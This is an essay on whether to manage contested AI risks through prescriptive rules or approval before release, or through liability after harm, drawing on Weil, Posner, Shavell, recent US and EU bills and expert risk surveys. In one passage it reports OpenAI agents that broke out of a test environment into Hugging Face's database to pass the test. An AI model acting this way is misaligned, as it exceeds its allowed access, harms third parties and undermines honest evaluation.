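# Prescriptive regulation before harm and liability after harm as ways to manage disputed AI risks

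## Rules before harm and liability after it

A government has two main legal tools for making a dangerous activity safer. It can require specific precautions in advance, or it can let people choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm they cause. Most countries use a mixture of the two for driving, medicines and building work. Lawmakers, officials and legal scholars now disagree about which tool to rely on more for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Informed people differ enormously about how dangerous the technology is, and some scholars argue that this is itself a reason to prefer payment after harm.

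Traffic law uses both tools. A driver who exceeds the speed limit can get a ticket even if she hurts nobody. A court examines how carefully she drove only if she injures someone, who can then sue her for the loss. Richard Posner (2010), in *Regulation (Agencies) versus Litigation (Courts)*, uses this example to distinguish control *ex ante*, before the harm, from control *ex post*, after it. Posner, then a US federal appeals judge, thought each had an obvious weakness. A speed limit is clear and cheap to enforce, but it ignores the weather, the traffic and the driver's skill, so it burdens many people who are driving fast and safely. A court can consider all those circumstances, but at far greater cost than handling a speeding ticket. A country can use both, and Posner describes American highway safety as a mosaic of speed limits, driving licences, vehicle design standards and injury suits.

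### What each tool demands

A prescriptive rule is a legal requirement to take or avoid a stated action, whether or not harm has occurred. Examples include speed limits and fire codes that require restaurants to install sprinklers. For AI, a legislature might require developers to test a model for certain dangerous abilities before releasing it.

An approval system is more demanding than an ordinary rule because a firm may not release its product until a public authority permits it. If the authority does nothing, the firm has to wait, whereas under an ordinary rule it could carry on. The United States regulates new medicines this way. The maker has to test the drug, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can refuse to let it on the market. Posner warns that compliance costs may rise sharply when a rule takes the form of a permit, and that a valuable permit gives people a reason to offer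 bribes.

Tort liability is a person's duty to compensate someone they have wrongfully or accidentally harmed, which the victim enforces through a civil lawsuit. Its two main forms are negligence, under which the person who caused the harm pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, and strict liability, under which they pay however careful they were. Keith Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, gives the standard example of strict liability, blasting with dynamite, where debris may land in the wrong place even when the crew does everything right. Most accident law uses negligence, and courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities such as blasting.

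A court also needs different information under the two forms of liability. Steven Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that under strict liability a court needs to observe only the harm (and, in a real case, who caused it). Under negligence it must also determine how much care would have been best and how much the defendant took.

Shavell returned to the timing of the two tools in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012), using a worked example. Suppose a sprinkler system costs $2,000, a restaurant fire does $100,000 of harm, and sprinklers cut the long-run chance of a fire from 4% to 1%. Expected harm, the probability of an accident multiplied by the size of the loss, falls from $4,000 to $1,000, so the $2,000 system saves $3,000. Under regulation, an inspector checks every restaurant for sprinklers at $500 a visit, while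 under negligence a court checks only the restaurants that burn. With sprinklers installed, only 1% of them do, so the court's checking costs an average of $5 per restaurant. The owner installs sprinklers under regulation because the penalty for going without them exceeds their $2,000 cost, and under negligence because she would otherwise expect to pay $4,000 in damages.

That result rests on the generous assumptions that inspectors and courts never make mistakes and that the owner can always pay. Shavell accepts that regulation may still be the better tool where injurers lack the money to pay or victims cannot prove what caused their injury. But the example shows that liability can also prevent harm. The owner buys the sprinklers before any fire because she expects to be sued if one causes damage. In *Mapping AI Policy*, Justin Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) likewise treat tort law as partly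 a response to harm and partly a way of preventing it. They also note that developers initially pay the cost of complying with a rule and usually pass it on to their customers, whereas under liability the victim suffers the loss first and must then try to recover it, which may be slow or unsuccessful.

### Harm to people outside the bargain

One reason for the state to use either tool is that the market protects customers better than it protects third parties. If a product harms only the people who buy it, the seller has some incentive to prevent the harm, since a company whose software keeps wrecking its customers' files will lose customers. Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, contrasts this with third-party harm, which falls on someone who is neither the seller nor the user of the system and so has no purchase to cancel or contract to renegotiate.

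In July 2026, for example, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) when the agents broke out of the test environment and into the database of another company, Hugging Face, to pass the test. Porcaro reports that the stolen data were fairly harmless, mostly answers to the test, and that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible. Hugging Face was affected because it happened to hold data the agents were looking for. It had not bought anything from OpenAI that it could return.

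A developer that counts only its own costs and revenues will spend too little on preventing accidents of this sort, because it does not bear the costs they impose on others. Economists call this a failure to internalise the harm. In principle, the developer and its potential victims could bargain in advance, with the victims paying for more safety or the developer paying for permission to take the risk, but nobody can arrange that with millions of potential victims who do not know who they are. A prescriptive rule addresses the problem by ordering the precaution, while liability makes the developer pay for the harm. Posner adds that the remedy must cost less than the harm it prevents, a condition that advocates of both tools tend to pass over.

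### Weil's reply to Frazier

Weil's June 2025 article was a reply to Kevin Frazier's *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published eight days earlier, which argued that it was too soon to rely heavily on tort law to manage AI. A federal judge had just allowed a mother to proceed with a wrongful-death suit against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google, and Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thought the lawsuit was justified but distrusted the system that would decide it. He argued that norms around AI were still forming, that nobody fully understood the technology, and that judges without technical training might steer its development by accident. If each state then wrote its own liability law, he thought, small companies would struggle to keep up. He also doubted the expertise of state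 regulators, and he wanted Congress to prevent the country from splitting into fifty regimes.

Weil agrees that AI is still poorly understood and disputed, but draws the opposite conclusion. Prescriptive rules impose costs up front, and stricter rules cost more. Passing one, he says, "requires social consensus about the underlying risks" and about what people will pay to reduce them. Without that consensus, a legislature may write a rule that is too weak to matter or so strict that it does more harm than good. Approval systems have the same problem, because an official has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones while experts still disagree. On Weil's account, liability doesn't require agreement in advance, because a court assigns responsibility after someone has been injured, and riskier systems cause more injuries and therefore lead to larger damages.

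Weil mainly has strict liability in mind. In a negligence suit over an SUV that hit a pedestrian, he observes, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether she should have bought a lighter car. He expects negligence suits over AI to be just as narrow, with courts asking whether a company followed established safety practices but not whether it should have built the system.

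Other scholars, writing in Lawfare, instead see tort law as useful but secondary, and say they would probably choose administrative regulation if they had to pick one.

Weil claims both that rules need agreement about risk and that liability needs less of it, and one claim could be true without the other. The first may be right, although legislatures often pass laws despite fierce disagreement. Liability may also need more agreement than it seems to, but from different people and at a later date.

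### One accident, three levels of precaution

An example with invented numbers shows what the agreement would have to be about. Suppose a developer is about to release an AI system that might cause an accident costing other people $1 billion. The developer can take no precautions, spend $2 million on basic ones that halve the probability of the accident, or spend $12 million on extensive ones that cut it by 90%. The best choice is the one with the lowest total of precaution costs and remaining expected harm. Shavell applies the same test to sprinklers.

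The table gives that total for three estimates of the starting probability, which is the chance of the accident if the developer takes no precautions. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Total cost if the starting probability is 0.1% | Total cost if it is 1% | Total cost if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | **$1m** | $10m | $50m |
| Basic | $2m | $2.5m | **$7m** | $27m |
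| Extensive | $12m | $12.1m | $13m | **$17m** |

Under the middle estimate, a 1% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected harm of $10 million. Basic precautions cost $2 million and reduce the chance to 0.5%, which lowers the expected harm to $5 million and brings the total to $7 million. Extensive precautions lower the expected harm to $1 million but cost $12 million, so the total is $13 million, which is worse for the developer than doing nothing.

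Basic precautions begin to pay for themselves when the probability of the accident reaches 0.4%, and the extra $10 million for extensive ones becomes worth spending at 2.5%. Two people can therefore agree about the size of the accident and the cost and effectiveness of each precaution, but disagree about what the developer should do. Someone who thinks the probability is 0.1% should oppose even the basic precautions, while someone who thinks it is 5% should insist on the extensive ones.

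The accident in this example is a contested risk, meaning that informed people give very different estimates of its probability, its size or the cost of reducing it. Real cases are worse because people also dispute the other figures.

A legislature that requires basic precautions here has made the right choice only if the true probability of the accident is between 0.4% and 2.5%. Strict liability appeals to Weil because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who owes $1 billion if the accident happens. But someone still has to judge which column of the table is correct, and under strict liability the developer has to do so first.

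### The choice in Washington

This became a practical political question in the autumn of 2026. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned and warned that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. Anthropic is one of the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down and asked the government to help.

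David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been President Trump's AI "czar" and still advised him, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they liked. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported that he rejected both a waiver of antitrust law and any approval process that would replace product liability, the branch of tort law that holds makers and sellers responsible for defective products. In a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he reminded the companies of their "massive product-liability exposure" if a model enabled a serious cyberattack. He had argued against an approval agency since at least June, when he said in an interview, covered in Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose its lead. By mid-September, according to Mint's *Trump adviser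 Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*, he was saying that AI needed no new regulation.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took the same line before a House committee. The surest guarantee of safety, he said in testimony that appears in FedScoop's *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, is that the creators are liable for what they build. A few days later he told CNBC that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted and that the government would not take responsibility for them, as Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*, recounts. Bessent accused the labs of wanting a liability exemption, which was a loose description of Amodei's request. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver so that rival companies could hold certain conversations about safety, and such a waiver would not stop an injured person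 from suing. (OpenAI, on the other hand, had earlier supported an Illinois bill to limit liability for harm from AI.)

Sacks and Bessent sound like Weil, but they were relying on existing law, which may not provide the strict liability he recommends. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence, and Weil has less faith in that form of liability. There are also few precedents on how careful a developer must be, or on how to divide blame between the developer and the customer who deployed the system, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. A legislature that wants strict liability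 for AI will probably have to pass a statute, which itself requires some political agreement.

The administration also supplemented liability with a prescriptive demand. Eastland reports that on October 9 the administration's new AI task force announced that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The task force did not specify the consequences of failing to do so.

Members of Congress have proposed both liability and regulation. One Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product-liability standards to AI developers (Stone, 2026, *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?*), and other proposals would create new federal rules. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects to treating the two as alternatives, since commercial aviation has both. At a hearing in May 2023, Senator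 Josh Hawley asked him why Congress should not simply let people sue, and Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law had gaps. By September 2026, Marcus considered Hawley a champion of both.

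## What a prescriptive rule must settle in advance

Weil doubts that a legislature can write a good rule about AI before people broadly agree on how dangerous it is. Suppose Congress wants to make the developer in the example above take precautions against its $1 billion accident. Congress has to decide which harm counts, which systems the rule covers, which precaution it requires, how much cost is acceptable and how a developer shows that it has complied. Each decision combines an estimate of fact with a value judgement, and people who agree about the facts can still disagree about the values.

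### Which harm, and whose systems

Recent American bills on frontier AI mostly concern catastrophes. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The invented accident, which costs exactly $1 billion, would not meet this definition, and neither would a series of separate accidents costing $900 million each.

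No research could show that a catastrophe begins at 51 casualties rather than 50. The threshold is a judgement about which losses deserve a government's attention, and other governments have set it elsewhere. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine schemes, including the EU AI Act, under which a serious incident can be the death of one person or a violation of someone's fundamental rights.

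The word "material" raises a question of fact. Someone who puts the chance of an accident at 0.1% may consider the risk immaterial, while someone who puts it at 5% would not. Both could vote for the same definition yet expect it to cover different things.

Drafters can also miss the harm they have in mind. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a dangerous system slowed or stopped. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

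Lawmakers usually decide which systems to cover by how much computing power a developer used in training, which officials can count before anyone knows what the model can do. The FRONTIER Act sets its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, as do two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The heaviest European duties start at 10²⁵. Using May 2026 estimates from the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore cover about six times as many models.

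Whether computing power is a good proxy for danger is an unsettled factual question. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in September 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. European officials can address this by designating a smaller model. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, American officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so they could correct the rule only if it covered too many models.

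Thresholds based on money mostly reflect a judgement about who should carry the burden. SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, although a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's. Obernolte and Trahan changed their minds about revenue thresholds within weeks. Their earlier proposal, a June 2026 discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. A well-funded company with nothing yet to sell would have been exempt. Their later FRONTIER Act has no revenue test for its basic duties, and for the heavier ones it counts development spending as well as revenue.

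### Which precaution, and at what cost

Unlike the drafters in the example, real drafters cannot choose between two packages of precautions with known effects. Nobody has measured how much a given safety test lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there has been no series of catastrophes to measure it against.

The dispute over California's SB 1047 was in large part about whether its requirements were clear. The bill would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train and to be able to shut it down. The state's attorney general could have sued if a model caused harm. In Myrow's 2024 NPR report, *California could be the first state to require standards*, Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, complained that companies making a general-purpose technology could hardly know what the bill required of them.

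Lawmakers have since found ways to avoid choosing the precaution themselves. Under SB 53, the developer writes and publishes its own safety framework. The EU AI Act sets four broad duties for the most powerful models (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity), and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies the detail. According to *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), Senate negotiators were discussing an even broader duty in September 2026, which was to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty that general is close to a negligence standard, because someone has to decide later what it required.

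The FRONTIER Act addresses cost with a formula under which a developer's mitigation is acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. Suppose the system in the example is worth $100 million to its users. Someone who holds the 5% view expects $50 million of harm if the developer takes no precautions. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so on a literal reading the developer need do nothing. Yet that person should want the developer to spend $12 million on extensive precautions, which would remove $45 million of the expected harm. The formula only compares releasing the model with not releasing it, so a developer can pass while leaving out precautions that are well worth their cost. It also lets a dollar of benefit to users cancel a dollar of expected loss to strangers, which many people would reject if the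 loss were a death.

The formula contains no numbers. Private verification organisations, which the Commerce Department would license, would judge whether the largest developers' precautions were adequate. They would have to decide whether the right probability was 0.1%, 1% or 5%, and the department would have to decide whether their methods were good enough. Two members of Congress who disagree about the probability can both vote for this arrangement, but the verifiers and the officials who license them would then face the same disagreement.

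### Showing compliance

A safety framework is harder to check than whether a restaurant has sprinklers, because a developer can publish one that covers every topic on the statutory list but says very little. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) gives the example of Elon Musk's xAI, whose framework describes its precautions in cursory, general terms and, in Bullock's view, still satisfies SB 53. California has no realistic way to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide.

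Outside audits are the usual remedy, but an auditor needs a standard and a reason to apply it. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, requires audits in line with generally accepted standards. Bullock points out that the developer hires and pays the auditor, and he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. The July text of the FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had passed turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a fix that the developer ignored.

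Good evidence from factories and building sites shows that checking compliance can reduce harm. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that California's workplace safety agency chose at random to inspect with 409 similar ones that it could have chosen but did not. Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The inspected firms showed no detectable loss of jobs or sales and were no more likely to close.

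The random choice matters because inspectors normally go where something has already gone wrong, and injuries tend to decline after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. The estimate is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the fall in injury rates of roughly 2% to 18%. Both groups were subject to the same safety rules, so the study measures the effect of inspection, not of the rules.

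If an audit cut the probability of the AI accident by the same 9.4%, it would be worth $4.7 million to someone who puts that probability at 5% and $94,000 to someone who puts it at 0.1%. Nobody knows whether an AI audit would work as well. The Californian inspectors looked for hazards their agency had understood for decades, and injuries were common enough for researchers to count.

### What a wrong rule costs

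The next table uses the same example to show the cost of an error in the legislature's probability estimate. For each estimate, it lists how much more each rule costs than the best choice.

| What the legislature requires | Loss if the starting probability is 0.1% | Loss if it is 1% | Loss if it is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3m | $33m |
| Basic precautions | $1.5m | $0 | $10m |
| Extensive precautions | $11.1m | $6m | $0 |

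If the 0.1% view is right, a law requiring extensive precautions wastes $11.1 million, because the developer spends $12 million to remove $0.9 million of expected harm. If the 5% view is right, requiring no precautions loses $33 million. The second mistake costs about three times as much as the first, although the reverse could be true if precautions were more expensive or the accident were smaller.

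A legislator can use these figures without knowing which view is right. Suppose she thinks the answer is either 0.1% or 5%, and the bill before her would require extensive precautions. Voting yes risks wasting $11.1 million, and voting no risks losing $33 million. The expected losses are equal when she gives the 5% view a probability of 11.1 / (11.1 + 33), or about 25%. Above that, she should vote yes even if she thinks the 5% view is probably wrong.

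The 25% figure assumes she has only two options. If she can amend the bill to require basic precautions instead, she should do so whenever she gives the 5% view a chance between about 6% and 49%. At 25%, the basic rule has an expected loss of $3.6 million, against more than $8 million for either alternative. She should require extensive precautions only if she finds the 5% view at least about as likely as the other. The calculation also assumes that a dollar wasted on precautions is as bad as a dollar of harm to strangers. Someone who thinks the harm is worse should require precautions at a lower probability.

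### How many people have to agree

Taken literally, Weil's claim that a rule needs social consensus is too strong, because a legislature can pass a rule without any member changing their mind about the risk. For example, a legislature might have 100 members, of whom 40 hold the 0.1% view and want no rule, 35 hold the 1% view and want basic precautions, and 25 hold the 5% view and want extensive precautions. No option is the first choice of a majority. But a bill requiring basic precautions would beat having no rule by 60 votes to 40, since members who hold the 5% view would also vote for it, and it would beat a bill requiring extensive precautions by 75 to 25.

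Requiring basic precautions is also a decent compromise, because its largest loss in the table is $10 million, the smallest worst case of the three rules. Weil reasonably fears that a divided legislature will choose badly, but a compromise rule can limit the damage.

Legislatures often need more than a simple majority to pass a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats cannot pass an ordinary AI bill if Republicans and the president oppose it. President Trump has objected to anything that might hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). In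 California, the governor vetoed SB 1047 after both houses had passed it.

Much of the disagreement is about who should test and regulate AI, and agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe would not settle it. In the Senate talks that Stan describes, the main dispute was over who should run the safety tests. In the House, it has been over whether states can add their own requirements. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have stopped them from doing so on transparency, audits and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, who had long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, is not formally a sponsor of the revision.

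### From publishing a plan to blocking a release

Some rules need far less agreement than others, and the simplest reason is that they cost less. Suppose writing and publishing a safety plan costs the developer $100,000. Someone who holds the 0.1% view should support the requirement if it lowers the probability of the accident by a tenth, and someone who holds the 5% view should support it if it lowers that probability by only one part in 500. People who would never agree on a $12 million precaution can agree on this one, although a requirement this cheap may achieve very little.

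Outside audits cost more and need agreement on who is competent to judge. With a fixed technical standard, lawmakers or officials must choose the precaution themselves, and many people doubt that they can do so in a field that changes this fast. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that favours independent verifiers, said in a statement on Capitol Releases, "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." In November 2025, for example, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, largely because the technical standards for complying with them were not ready. A bar on release needs the most agreement, because an official has to decide whether the whole product is acceptable.

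Recent bills roughly fit this order. The table draws on accounts from CSIS, the Future of Privacy Forum, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Law or bill | Coverage | Main demands | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations; main duties above $500m in revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
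| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | Much the same, with a 72-hour reporting deadline | Signed in December 2025 |
| EU AI Act | At least 10²⁵ operations, or official designation | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Law since 2024 |
| Great American AI Act | Over 10²⁶ operations and $50m in revenue | Published framework; licensed outside verification for large developers | Discussion draft, since split into separate bills |
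| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Over 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties by revenue and spending | Published framework, yearly audit; licensed verification for the largest developers | Introduced in July 2026; Trahan has revised it |
| California SB 1047 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training cost | Testing, shutdown ability, suits by the attorney general | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced AI models | Approval before release | Introduced on December 3, 2026 |

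CSIS concludes that the strictest state proposals failed and that the modest ones, which largely matched what companies were already doing, became law. Drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement. CSIS attributes the removal to industry opposition, and companies have reasons to oppose a costly rule even when they agree that the risk is real. Weil could therefore cite this history only as limited evidence that a divided legislature produces weak rules.

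Liability fared no better than strict rules in these fights. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that state bills after SB 1047 moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because that bill was controversial. If new liability needed less agreement than new rules, one would expect bills to have moved towards liability instead. Weil can reply that ordinary tort law already applies to AI developers, though the strict liability he prefers would probably need a new statute.

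Support for outside audits has since grown. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Representative Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat, both the large developers and the safety advocates now support disclosure and outside audits. Hashim and colleagues report that even the Trump administration, which generally prefers that companies police themselves, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

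Opinion on stronger measures can also change quickly. A CSIS analysis running to June 2026 found that compulsory shutdown powers had lost support. After a summer in which AI systems escaped from their tests, Lieu was pressing for his shutdown bill and Newsom had published expert recommendations that went well beyond SB 53. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes recommendations for state-set safety standards, compulsory independent testing and a power to order a dangerous model's immediate shutdown. The experts also proposed letting the state cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These are still proposals, but Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, was now promoting ideas at least as strict.

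### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The drafters of an ordinary rule can ignore the product's value, since they need only ask whether a precaution is worth taking. An official who approves or refuses a release must decide whether the product is worth having at all, given the risk that remains.

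For a moderate accident, that may be easy. Suppose again that the system is worth $100 million to its users. Even on the 5% view, precaution costs and expected harm total $17 million with extensive precautions, so an official who holds any of the three views should allow the system's release with suitable precautions. Delay is the larger danger. If the official takes six months to decide and users lose half the benefit, the wait costs $50 million, more than any mistake in the table of wrong rules.

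If the accident were a hundred times larger, at $100 billion, and extensive precautions still cost $12 million and cut its probability by 90%, people holding any of the three views would favour those precautions. Officials could therefore require them without agreeing on the probability. But the total of precaution costs and expected harm would be $22 million on the 0.1% view, $112 million on the 1% view and $512 million on the 5% view. An official with the lowest estimate should approve a model worth $100 million, while officials with the other two estimates should refuse. People who disagree fiftyfold about the probability can thus agree on what the developer must do but not on whether it may release the model. Weil's objection to approval systems is therefore strongest for catastrophic risks, which are the reason most people want such a system.

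The official also needs to decide who bears the burden of proof. Under an approval system, the developer normally has to show that its model is safe enough, so the model stays off the market if the evidence is weak. If the government instead has to show that the model is dangerous, the developer can release it on the same weak evidence. Neither arrangement is neutral. Better measurement would make the choice matter in fewer cases, but it wouldn't determine which arrangement to adopt.

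An approval system also needs people who can assess models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, check models before release. The requirement would work only to the extent that the agency had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. Under the MONITOR Act, independent verifiers would do much of this work.

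The US government has already blocked an AI model without an agreed standard for doing so. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. On June 12 the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to stop the company from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5, a model of the same class. Bullock explains that, in practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 from the public altogether. He says officials improvised what was in effect a licensing regime from powers meant for other purposes, and gave the company no due process. He wants Congress to pass a proper framework before the next such case. Hashim and colleagues see the MONITOR Act as effectively writing the administration's current approach into law.

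## How far experts disagree about AI risk, and why

The example's three estimates of the chance of an accident, 0.1%, 1% and 5%, differ by up to a factor of fifty. People who follow AI closely differ by far more. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the risk of human extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a show about AI, told Shapira that the chance of doom by 2050 was "literally zero" (*There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*).

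People who publicly give a figure for AI risk tend to hold strong views, so surveys are a better guide to what experts in general believe. Survey results still depend heavily on who responds and on the exact questions.

### What the surveys found

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, surveys a standing panel on AI every month. The panel's experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters, who were very accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

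The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the survey of May and June 2026, in which panellists estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They gave one estimate for slow progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and another for rapid progress, in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. Participants in the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament had answered a question about a catastrophe of the same size, but it didn't specify the pace of progress. The table gives the median estimates.

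| Who answered | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |

The 2026 figures for rapid progress are close to the 2022 experts' unconditional figures. But the two groups contain different people, so the table can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied.

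The 2026 panel thought a smaller disaster was much more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by the end of 2050, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, and the public 35%. Fifty deaths is close to the casualty threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A legislator who trusts this panel should therefore expect the kind of event the bill covers, even if she thinks AI is very unlikely to kill a tenth of humanity.

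Another large study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced more alarming numbers. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The worst level meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. Assuming nobody took additional precautions, the experts gave this worst level an average probability of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons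 design that could cause mass harm.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the panel's. Its experts gave even a 50-death event only about a 15% chance by 2031 (a 62% chance by 2050, times a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031 if it happens). The Delphi experts gave higher odds to a catastrophe from a single kind of risk over roughly the same period. Part of the gap arises because the Delphi study counted intangible harms and reported averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Its experts also rated only the risks they specialised in, and specialists probably worry more than most people about the dangers they study. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that worried people may be more likely to answer such surveys.

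Estimates of AI risk can depend heavily on who is surveyed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reused a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. People attending a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version before the event began, and their median was about 50%.

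### Probability, pace, effect and cost

The probability of a catastrophe is only one of the things in dispute. By the test in the first section, a precaution is worth buying if:

probability of the accident × share of that probability the precaution removes × size of the loss > cost of the precaution

The basic precautions in the example, which halve the chance of an accident for $2 million, pass this test once that chance exceeds 0.4%. The threshold would rise to 4% if they removed only 5% of that chance, or if they still halved it but cost $20 million. A tenfold disagreement about what a precaution achieves or costs therefore matters as much as a tenfold disagreement about the danger.

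The more worried person may even be the one who opposes the rule. Someone who puts the probability of harm at 5% but thinks the basic precautions would remove only 2% of that risk expects them to save $1 million and cost $2 million. Someone who puts the probability at 1% but thinks the precautions would halve it expects them to save $5 million for the same cost.

People also dispute how fast AI will progress. Faster progress raises the probability of an accident by any given date and leaves governments less time to prepare. In *The Three AI Pills*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what it will be able to do. The panel's figures suggest that the pace of progress is an important part of the dispute, since its median for 2100 is five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress. But people can agree about the pace and still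 disagree about the danger. Prakash Narayanan expects AI to be improving itself within a year, but he thinks doom is impossible because competition among many AIs and the need for somebody to pay for every data centre will stop any one AI from taking over.

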